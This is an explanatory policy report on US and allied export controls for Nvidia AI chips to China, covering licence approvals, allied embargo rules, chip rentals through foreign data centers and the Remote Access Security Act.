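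Deliveries then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter it reported on November 17. That day its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the shipments had stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia also left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. The halt came a week after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive.

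The fullest figures on licences come from Congress. The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to give licence records to the leaders of certain committees on request, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published some of these records on November 19. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

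That is about a quarter of what the companies requested. The committee did not announce how many of the remaining 2.5 million chips BIS refused, and some applications may have been pending or withdrawn. The approved chips were also not necessarily delivered. At an assumed price of about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved.

Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some recipients were added only after BIS had cleared them. That list is separate from the Entity List and does not itself bar a company from receiving exports, so the approvals did not necessarily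 break the January rule. They do show that BIS and the Pentagon can judge the same company very differently.

### The empty office in Beijing

The best-known complaint about the licences concerns New Matrix and comes from a New York Times investigation by Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), republished in English by The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). The reporters visited the 17-month-old company's listed address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, and found an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not include the company, and the park's property managers had no record of it.

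Chinese corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to a private equity fund that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2024. 彭 (2026), writing for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, identifies the fund as Wise Road. Two analysts who examined the records told the Times that New Matrix may be a front for companies associated with the fund. The US government has not confirmed this.

The Times reported that New Matrix had approval to assemble H200s into servers, which would make it an intermediary and not necessarily the final user. Some retellings have changed this, such as Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, which describes New Matrix and a second company with an empty office as approved purchasers. No one has reported how many chips New Matrix was due to handle, or whether it received any.

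BIS approved a company whose premises reporters could not find, although assembling servers takes a building and staff. The empty office does not prove that New Matrix is a front, because Chinese companies often register at one address and work at another. The January rule may have made the lack of known premises easier to miss, since its conditions on customer screening and physical security apply to the final recipient and not to an assembler. The rule's ban on Entity List companies covers everyone in the transaction, but the blacklisted party was a fund connected to New Matrix's owners, not the company itself. The suspended Affiliates Rule would have extended the ban to New Matrix only if listed companies owned at least half of it.

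BIS could have found most of these warning signs by reading corporate records and sending someone to the address, without a full end-use check after delivery. Its staff may have had little time to look. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubts that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia is doing enough to make sure buyers follow the licence terms. Mast's committee also says Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries, though these companies may not be fronts.

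### The case for selling

Trump's stated reasons for allowing the sales were American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The returns so far are modest. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise about $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their sale price. H200 sales in the summer of 2026 made up a far smaller share of Nvidia's revenue than the 13% that China accounted for in 2024. All the chips that BIS approved would have been worth about $26 billion at the same assumed price of $30,000 each.

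Huang argued that selling chips to China would keep its AI developers dependent on Nvidia. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Chinese developers have less reason to switch if they keep buying Nvidia chips. In April, Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country." Kessler made a similar case in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

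Sales could also slow Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by taking away customers whose money and feedback help them improve. This depends on Chinese companies being free to choose Nvidia, and Beijing has not let them. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI processors had shrunk to almost nothing by May 2026. James reported in August that Chinese-made chips were dominating the market even as the first H200s arrived. Liu, in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount*, reported that Beijing wanted a small number of H200s to relieve a shortage. Some Biden-era officials had warned of a similar outcome, arguing that Nvidia's chips would help Chinese AI companies get by until China's own chipmakers caught up, according to a New York Times story summarized by Ben's Bites.

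Briefly's *Nvidia's Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* notes that White House officials also pointed to smuggling as evidence that the old restrictions did not work. But China's largest AI companies were still short of chips, which suggests that smuggling did not meet demand and that the restrictions were limiting supply.

### The case against selling

Opponents worry most about what China could do with the extra computing power. At a hearing in January, Mast said that if Nvidia's chips were "sold freely" to the Chinese Communist Party, China would probably overtake the United States in AI. The expert witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead, but also warned that the chips could speed up its AI and military programs (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). A week later, the committee voted 42–2 for a bill to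 require licences for certain chips, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026).

The January rule still tightly restricts sales, and much less computing power reached China than was approved. Eighty thousand H200s would still be a substantial resource. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data center in 2024 to train frontier models with 100,000 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s. But several Chinese companies would be sharing the H200s, and by late 2026 the leading American developers were using far more computing power than that. Delivery of all 880,000 approved chips would have given Chinese companies 11 times as much computing power as 80,000 chips.

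A Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). This is some evidence of military demand, and it shows that the licence conditions did not keep H200s from a buyer they were written to exclude. The purchase does not establish whether a licensed buyer resold the chips, which would break the rules, or whether they were smuggled.

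Selling to China may also weaken the American position with allies. The United States has spent years asking the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, which has cost those companies revenue. That request is harder to make while American companies sell China finished AI chips and the US Treasury takes 25%. American officials can reply that they still withhold their best chips, and that older chips do not help China build its own factories. An allied government loosening its own controls and citing the H200 as a reason would be better evidence than sales figures, which cannot settle this argument.

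## European, British and Japanese embargo rules for the same chips

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan also tie technology controls to arms embargoes, but more loosely than the United States does. BIS presumes it will deny AI chips to almost any buyer in an embargoed country, civilian or military. The allied rules use embargoes mainly in "catch-all" controls, which let a government require a licence for unlisted goods because of who might use them or how. A government can therefore treat a Chinese retailer and a Chinese missile factory differently when they order the same server.

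### United Nations embargoes

A Security Council arms embargo binds every UN member, and the EU, Britain and Japan all take these embargoes into account in their technology controls. But China and Russia can each veto a resolution, so the Council will not embargo either of them. A list based only on UN embargoes would include Libya and Somalia but not China, the main target of the chip controls.

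Most UN embargoes cover weapons and related equipment, and governments decide for themselves whether to also restrict commercial technology. North Korea is an exception because Resolution 2397 of December 2017 bans all exports to the country in the customs categories for machinery and electrical goods, which include computers and chips.

### Article 4 of the EU regulation

The EU's main law on goods with both civilian and military uses is Regulation 2021/821. Its Annex I lists goods that need a licence to leave the EU. Under Article 4, unlisted goods also need a licence if they are intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military items that left the EU illegally, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*.

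An exporter needs the licence once its national authority tells it that the goods may be for one of these uses. An exporter that already knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

Article 4 defines military use narrowly, as putting the goods into military equipment, using them as production, test or analytical equipment for military items, or using unfinished products in a plant that makes such items. A server that simulates missile flight might count as analytical equipment, but one that an army uses to plan supply routes or translate intercepted messages probably would not.

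Member states can also require a licence when an exporter merely has "grounds for suspecting" one of these uses. Fifteen have done so, and Belgium has in part, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026). The 11 that have not include Germany, France and the Netherlands. An Italian company that suspects its customer supplies an embargoed army must therefore apply for a licence, while a German company with the same suspicion does not have to.

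### Whether China counts as embargoed

On June 27, 1989, three weeks after the killings around Tiananmen Square, European leaders meeting in Madrid agreed to "an embargo on trade in arms with China," according to the text reproduced in SIPRI's *Council of Ministers Declaration on China* (2016). They did not say what counted as arms. The EU's online Sanctions Map describes the measure as a political declaration and lists no legal acts under it.

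Regulation 2021/821 has its own definition of an arms embargo. According to the text on EU Monitor, the EU's own embargoes count only if they were imposed by a decision or common position adopted by the Council, where national ministers make EU law. The Madrid declaration came from the European Council, the summit of national leaders, and was neither a decision nor a common position. Read literally, the regulation does not treat China as embargoed, so Article 4's military-use control does not apply to it.

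The literal reading of Article 4 is stronger, and British practice supports it. Britain was in the EU for most of the past 37 years and had an arms embargo on China, but it did not apply its military end-use control to China until 2022. A government could still argue that the EU has called the measure an arms embargo for all 37 years and that Article 4 should be read in that light.

Member states also differ on what the embargo itself prohibits. The Government of Sweden's *Sanctions against China* explains that each country interprets it under national law because the EU has no detailed common definition. Britain and France have taken different approaches, according to SIPRI's *EU arms embargo on China*.

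### The EU's chip threshold

The status of the 1989 embargo now matters less for the most powerful AI chips, because the EU lists them by performance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added entry 3A501.a.16, which took effect on November 15, 2025 and covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. Computers that contain them fall under entry 4A507. The EU calculates TPP the same way BIS does. Exports of listed goods from the EU always require authorization, as the software company AEB notes in *Check your material master* (2026), even if the buyer is civilian and the destination is not under embargo.

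The EU usually copies its dual-use control list from international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls. Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new entries. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes how the EU bypassed this obstacle with a "500 series" of entries. The legal basis is that all the EU member states accepted extra commitments as Wassenaar members, even though Wassenaar as a whole had not adopted them.

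The EU's 2025 threshold is a TPP of 6,000, higher than the American limit of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, falls between the two at 4,992. The EU entry also has no test for performance density. A European data center replacing its old A100 servers could therefore sell them to a civilian buyer in China without needing a licence under this entry.

The EU may since have narrowed that gap. An update that took effect on November 20, 2026 added more advanced computing chips and assemblies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Member states can also put weaker chips on their national control lists, and other member states can then require licences for the same items (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

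### Britain's military end-use control

Britain inherited the EU's catch-all control and widened it on May 19, 2022 by adding China, Hong Kong and Macau to the destinations it treats as embargoed under that control. The UK government's *NTE 2022/17* (2022) specified that this did not change the extent of Britain's partial arms embargo on China.

The same reform extended the control to goods for use by an embargoed country's armed forces, police or intelligence services, or by anyone doing research or procurement for them. A server used to plan an army's supply routes would now be covered. The government can refuse a licence only if the export could have a serious consequence, such as internal repression or a threat to British security. Medical goods and ordinary consumer products are exempt.

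This wider control applies only after the government has told the exporter in writing that it needs a licence. Under the UK government's *Military end-use controls* guidance, an exporter that knows a Chinese military laboratory will use its goods should seek advice and consider applying for a licence, but the guidance does not say it must. Exporters must contact the government if they know the goods are for making or maintaining weapons. Under the American rules, by contrast, an exporter's own knowledge is often enough to require a licence.

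One example in the guidance is a university laboratory in an embargoed country that buys equipment for civilian research but shares it with teams working for the military. The government could require a licence for that sale. The problem is worse with AI servers, because many users can share one over a network.

As of May 2026, Britain treated 17 destinations as embargoed, all of which are also in Country Group D:5. The American list has four more: Afghanistan, Cuba, Eritrea and Nicaragua. BIS would presumptively deny a license to export an AI chip to the Nicaraguan army, but Britain's military end-use control would not apply to that buyer. British regulations due to take effect on December 1, 2026 amend the underlying country lists, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

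Britain's military end-use control covers only goods that are not on its control list. Goods on that list need a licence for export to China whoever the buyer is. The guidance names chipmaking equipment and quantum technology among the goods the government most often stops under the end-use control, but not AI chips.

### Japan's catch-all controls

Japan's export order has a table of countries under UN arms embargoes, and exporters have long had to take more care with unlisted goods going to those countries. China is not in the table. For conventional weapons risks in countries outside it, Japan used to rely mainly on the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to tell exporters when they needed a permit.

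Japan changed its export rules on October 9, 2025, after finding Japanese machine tools and electronics in weapons used against Ukraine. Exporters of certain unlisted goods must now check the buyer and intended use for themselves, and apply for a permit if either raises concerns about conventional weapons. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), a Japanese law firm, explains that the requirement applies to exports outside "Group A," a set of countries with strict export controls of their own. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) gives integrated circuits as an example of the goods covered but does not mention complete servers.

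METI also publishes a list of foreign organizations that may be involved in weapons programs. The version that took effect on the same day had 835 entries from 15 countries and regions (METI, 2025). The list helps exporters decide which customers need a closer look, and the ministry stresses that it is not an embargo list.

These changes make UN embargoes less important in Japan's system, because exporters now have to investigate Chinese buyers even though China is under no UN embargo. METI's summary of its 2025 additions to the list of controlled goods includes a type of reprogrammable chip but no performance threshold for AI chips. An exporter would still have to check the full list for controls added in other years.

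The allies' rules on Russia are much closer to the American ones. Japan bans exports of semiconductors and computers to Russia and Belarus, including models not on its ordinary control list. The EU and Britain also have broad bans on technology for Russia. The systems therefore differ mostly on China.

### The same server from four countries

Suppose an online retailer in Hangzhou orders a server with eight H200s to recommend products to its customers. The retailer has no military ties and is on no government's blacklist. The H200 is well above both the American and European thresholds. The table shows which licences the seller would need, depending on where the server ships from.

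| Ships from | Local rule | American rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Same as the American rule | Licence needed; BIS reviews case by case |
| Germany | Licence needed under 4A507 | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |
| United Kingdom | Licence needed if the server is on the UK list; otherwise only if the government informs the exporter of a military risk | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |
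| Japan | Permit needed if the server is on Japan's list; otherwise probably not for this buyer | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |

The German authority considers the intended use, the risk of diversion and national security policy. It has no EU-wide presumption of denial to apply, and could well approve a sale to a retailer. The seller would still need permission from BIS, because the American rules also cover shipments of controlled goods from one foreign country to another (reexports). BIS's case-by-case review covers only H200s shipped from the United States, so the retailer's best chance of a licence is to buy from an American exporter, even though Britain or Japan might not require a licence at all.

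If the server contained A100s instead, the German seller would not need a licence under the EU's 2025 entry. BIS would still require one and presume denial, so American law may be the only law that blocks the sale of a chip in this range.

### Intermediaries and American reexport rules

A German distributor might sell the H200 server to a reseller in London without knowing that the reseller plans to send it to Hangzhou. An EU general authorization lets companies ship most listed goods to Britain without an individual licence. Once the server is in Britain, British law governs its export. If the server is not on the British list and the government has not contacted the reseller, the reseller can send it to China without any European authority having reviewed the sale.

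Selling the chips without a BIS licence would still be illegal under American law, even if the London reseller has no office in the United States, because the chips remain subject to the EAR. Assembling the server in Europe would not avoid the American rules either, as Hamamoto (2026) warns in *EU 500-Series Controls Explained*, though he still hears companies suggest it.

Suppose a broker in Paris arranges for a Chinese buyer to purchase AI servers located in Malaysia. The EU's export licence requirement does not apply because the servers never enter the EU. EU brokering controls depend on the uses listed in Article 4, which do not include ordinary civilian use in China. Fifteen member states have extended their brokering controls to unlisted goods, but France and Germany have not. The broker could still be liable under American law for helping with an unlicensed reexport.

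American reexport rules therefore fill most of the legal gap for Nvidia chips, but they are harder to enforce abroad. British customs officers need a basis in British law to seize the London reseller's server, and many extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. BIS can cut the reseller off from American goods by adding it to the Entity List, which would be a serious penalty for an established distributor but not for a shell company set up for a single deal.

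Allied governments can also act against intermediaries. Japan's Russia sanctions ban exports to 56 named organizations in third countries, 31 of them in China. Since October 2025, Japan's trade ministry, METI, has also been able to require a permit for unlisted goods going to a Group A country, such as Britain or Germany, if it suspects they will be diverted. British guidance allows the government to stop a sale to a distributor in a friendly country if the goods could end up with an embargoed country's navy.

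Washington needs its allies' help, but they do not always welcome its rules. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* reported on November 30, 2026 that the EU had told the United States not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe. European governments can object to those restrictions and still help track down a smuggled server, but they are more likely to prioritize the case when the sale also breaks their own law.

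## Renting restricted chips abroad, and the bill to control it

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not get a licence to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could usually rent them. The chips stayed in a data center in Malaysia, Japan or the United States, and the company used them over the internet. BIS did not consider this an export, because the customer never received a chip. By 2026, Chinese companies were probably getting more computing power this way than from all the foreign AI chips they had legally bought.

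### Why BIS treated renting as a service

BIS took this position long before anyone rented chips to train large AI models. In January 2009, it answered a company that had asked how the EAR applied to cloud computing (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The EAR cover the shipment or transmission of goods, software and technology. A company that lets customers run programs on its computers does not send them any of these, so BIS concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about its customers' nationality. It was also not the exporter of any results a foreign customer downloaded.

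Under the opinion, a provider could still be exporting if it sent its customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions for using the system. American providers also needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In November 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* extended the reasoning to software. If a foreign customer uses a program on an American server without downloading it, the bureau does not consider the program exported.

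As a result, American export controls did not stop data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the headquarters test, an exporter needed a licence to send AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to a Malaysian data center that rented them to the same subsidiary.

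The opinions did not distinguish between China and the other D:5 countries, but BIS warned in 2009 that providers might also need Treasury Department permission to serve some destinations. An American cloud company could rent chips to a customer from China or Zimbabwe much more easily than to one from Iran or Cuba, which are under Treasury embargoes. BIS had also advised earlier that some cloud access could trigger its "catch-all" controls on weapons and military users, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese bank or video app would not normally trigger those controls.

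### 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced a group of Blackwell chips from California to a data center in Indonesia, where a Shanghai company had arranged to use them. The deal involved five organizations. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the investigation.

| Party | Part in the deal | Position under the export rules |
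|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, California | Sold the chips to Aivres | A sale within the United States is not an export |
| Aivres, California | Found the Chinese customer and sold the servers to Indosat | Could ship to an Indonesian buyer without a licence |
| Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Jakarta | Bought and housed the servers | Could rent them to foreign customers |
| INF Tech, Shanghai | Signed the rental contract | Could use the chips remotely, but an exporter would have needed a licence to sell them to it |
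| Fudan University, Shanghai | Sent representatives to the negotiations | Was not on the Entity List and did not sign the contract |

Aivres builds AI servers. A third of its parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. The listing restricted exports to Inspur but did not stop Nvidia from selling to Aivres, an American company in which Inspur had an indirect stake. The Affiliates Rule would not have stopped the sales either, because Inspur's stake is below the rule's 50% threshold.

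Aivres introduced Indosat, a telecommunications company, to INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health care. Indosat waited until INF Tech had signed as the customer for the servers, then paid about $100 million for 32 racks with 72 Blackwell chips each, or 2,304 chips. The racks were in place in Jakarta by October 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to ship them there if BIS had enforced it.

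Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal. INF Tech said it does no research with military applications and complies with American export controls. Its founder, Qi Yuan, also heads Fudan's AI institute. Critics of such deals argue that Beijing can compel any Chinese company or university to help the state. Indosat's chief executive said American and Chinese customers face the same regulation, and Nvidia said its compliance team clears its partners before they receive shipments.

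The headquarters test covers chips that are "for" a Chinese company. On the usual reading, these chips were for Indosat, which owned and ran them, but there is some room for argument because Indosat already had a Chinese customer under contract when it bought them. BIS now appears less willing to accept that all such deals were lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the November rule as making "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served companies from D:5 countries.

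The chips stayed in Jakarta, so the deal did not need a licence, although PC Gamer describes them as having made their way to China.

### How much computing Chinese companies rent

INF Tech is a small customer by industry standards. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt an advanced AI model but far too few to train a new one. China's biggest technology companies rent on a larger scale. In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

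ByteDance also planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia said the arrangement was legal. Many of these customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so ending the rentals early would be expensive.

Nobody publishes a total for restricted chips rented abroad, so researchers estimate it in H100-equivalents, which count chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second compared with an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so ByteDance's Malaysian cluster would count as about 90,000 and INF Tech's as about 5,800. The unit ignores differences in memory and software, which can matter a great deal when chips run a model that answers users' questions.

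In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zakaria estimated that China could remotely use a median of about 1.03 million H100-equivalents. He assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster, including a large one that Oracle and ByteDance have in the Malaysian state of Johor. For data centers in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia, he based the ranges on tender documents and news reports. He then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks random values from the ranges and adds them up. The result was between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

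Zakaria estimated that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so renting supplied more than a third of the total. Chips made by Chinese companies supplied about 904,000, legal purchases of foreign chips about 460,000, and smuggling about 452,000. Nvidia's Hopper sales to China in the quarter it reported in November would add only about 80,000.

Corvino, in a companion article also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, instead estimated how much computing China's AI companies need. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, although he admits to a lot of guesswork. His result supports Zakaria's total more than it supports the figure for renting, because the totals would still match if Zakaria had overestimated rentals and underestimated smuggling by the same amount.

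*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing left about 16 million. Subtracting the chips that leading American AI developers use and adjusting for Nvidia's smaller customers left about 9 million. That is the whole rental market, which serves customers worldwide, so it is a poor guide to China's share. The lower limit of 670,000 comes from news reports, press releases and earnings calls, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if those reports are accurate.

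Both writers rely heavily on the same few reported projects, some of which may not be fully built, so a range of roughly 600,000 to 1.8 million is more useful than any single number. Estimates of the effect on China also depend on how many chips it is thought to have at home. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, calculates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's computing power by about 60%. Zakaria counts more chips inside China, so his figures give almost the same increase, 57%, from much more renting.

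Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large-scale training, because of delays on long-distance connections. This is hard to reconcile with Tan's account of Alibaba and ByteDance training models in Southeast Asia. During training, most of the data travels between chips in the same building, so the distance to the engineers matters little. A commenter on Zakaria's article suggested Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

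### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR, lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list, so BIS could require a licence for it and punish companies that provide it without one. The bill alone would not stop any rentals, because BIS would still have to write rules on which chips, customers and uses needed a licence.

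An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the current bill, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). In the debate, Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the case for the bill as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

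Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons had introduced a narrower bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. The table compares the House's *Remote Access Security Act* with the Senate's 2025 bill of the same name.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Which items | Anything under the 2018 Act's jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, such as AI chips |
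| Which services | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure only |
| What the Commerce Secretary must find | The use "could pose" a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

Neither bill uses Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo list. The Senate bill covers four countries on that list, but companies from the other 17 could keep renting chips. The House bill could apply to customers from any country, including American allies. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor of the House bill, seems to have confused the two. He told the House that his bill covered persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, the four countries in the Senate version.

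The required finding of risk may matter as much as the list of countries. BIS could act under the House bill because a Chinese company might use rented chips to design weapons, while the Senate bill would require the Commerce Secretary to determine that the use had already demonstrated a serious risk. The Senate bill's examples include training models that help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

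The Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure covers only what the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls "Infrastructure as a Service," in which the customer rents processors and storage and installs its own software. With "Platform as a Service," the provider also supplies and manages the tools for building programs, and with "Software as a Service," the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot. IAPS objects that a Chinese company could avoid the Senate bill by training its model on a managed platform. It wants the Senate to add platforms to the definition, including services for training and adapting AI models.

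The House bill's definition of remote access seems broad enough to include finished software, so BIS might be able to decide which foreigners may use an American chatbot. IAPS thinks Congress should say clearly whether it wants to give BIS that power.

The Senate had not voted on its version by July 30, 2026, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. The firm thought the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. As of early December, there was no sign that it had become law.

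### Whether BIS already had the power

McCormick argued that Congress had to act because BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign adversaries train AI models on American chips through the cloud, according to his office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Representative Gabe Amo, who led the Democratic side of the House debate, said more cautiously that current law does not "explicitly cover" remote access. BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions support both statements, because BIS cannot require a licence for renting out computing if it is not subject to the EAR.

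However, BIS can restrict how people use a chip as a condition of allowing its export, as it already did with some computers in 2009. Companies could then export certain computers under a standing permission called License Exception APP, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them in person or over a network. BIS explained in its 2009 opinion that these conditions still applied to computers that provided a service outside the EAR. It exempted cloud systems because nobody could tell which machine a customer was using.

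Tan points out that BIS could have included conditions on remote access in its licences for AI chips, but had historically chosen not to. The January 2026 rule has since set conditions on remote customers for the H200.

BIS therefore had a good deal of power over foreign data centers that needed its permission to buy chips. It had much less over those that did not, such as Indosat's, although it could create a licence requirement for them, as it did in November 2026.

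Chip rentals from data centers inside the United States are the hardest for BIS to control. If a cloud company in Virginia buys chips from Nvidia and rents them to a customer in Shanghai, nobody has exported, reexported or transferred a chip abroad. Tan says BIS has limited tools to restrict such rentals, even when the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to regulate such rentals directly. Without it, tighter rules on foreign data centers could push Chinese customers toward American ones.

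In June 2026, the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic, an American AI developer, a letter that used existing controls on military-intelligence users to require a licence for exporting two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter defined an export as sending or taking a model out of the country, which does not obviously describe a foreigner typing questions into a chatbot. Anthropic cut off access anyway, so IAPS assumes that the company read the letter as covering remote use. IAPS is unsure whether current law allows the government to control remote use. Anthropic's compliance does not settle the question, since a company may obey a doubtful order while it negotiates. A company that challenged a penalty in court could cite BIS's opinions and quote McCormick in its defense.

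### Verifying cloud customers

Any control on renting depends on knowing who the customer is. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers rather than export control law, so it did not matter whether renting counted as an export.

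Commerce did not put the proposal into effect, and Zakaria was still urging it to do so in 2026. He asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him. King writes that if cloud providers keep such a figure, they do not share it with the public or, as far as King knows, with the government.

The 2024 proposal would have made it easier to count the Chinese customers of American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. It would have revealed little about the Jakarta deal, because Indosat is an Indonesian company renting out its own servers. To impose a requirement on Indosat, the US would have to attach a condition to the chips or use a law like the Remote Access Security Act.

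Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said companies need legal clarity before they can report customers they suspect. The bill might help providers already worried about a customer, but those that earn much of their income from Chinese companies would have little reason to use it.

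### Renting compared with selling

The best argument for renting is that the chips stay where the United States and its partners have some control over them. A data center operator in Malaysia can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas nobody can switch off an ordinary Nvidia server once it is in Shenzhen. Some military uses, including autonomous weapons and decisions during battle, also require physical possession of the chips. But Tan considers remote access more than enough for training advanced models and analyzing intelligence.

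Renting may also let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese AI developers are doing. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. The law is much less useful when an Indonesian or Japanese company runs the data center. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries for this reason, which would mean that most of their renting is harder for American agencies to monitor.

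Cloud companies can monitor what customers run on their machines but generally say they do not, partly to protect privacy. They know how many chips each customer has rented and for how long, which is enough to spot a very large training run. Even if they did monitor customers, they would have more trouble telling whether a model that analyzes satellite images was for crop insurance or for finding targets.

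Tan describes how customers could also hide by renting through shell companies, disguising their location with virtual private networks and dividing a large job among several data centers so that its full size isn't visible at any one of them. A rental company may also be dishonest about where its chips are, as American officials suspected of Megaspeed, a Singapore company.

The power to cut customers off has limited value because a company that loses access keeps every model it has already trained and can copy it to chips in China. Washington may still gain bargaining power by threatening a cutoff, but Tan notes that it can do so only once. He also expects Beijing would retaliate. When the United States issued the Affiliates Rule in 2025, China responded with sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets.

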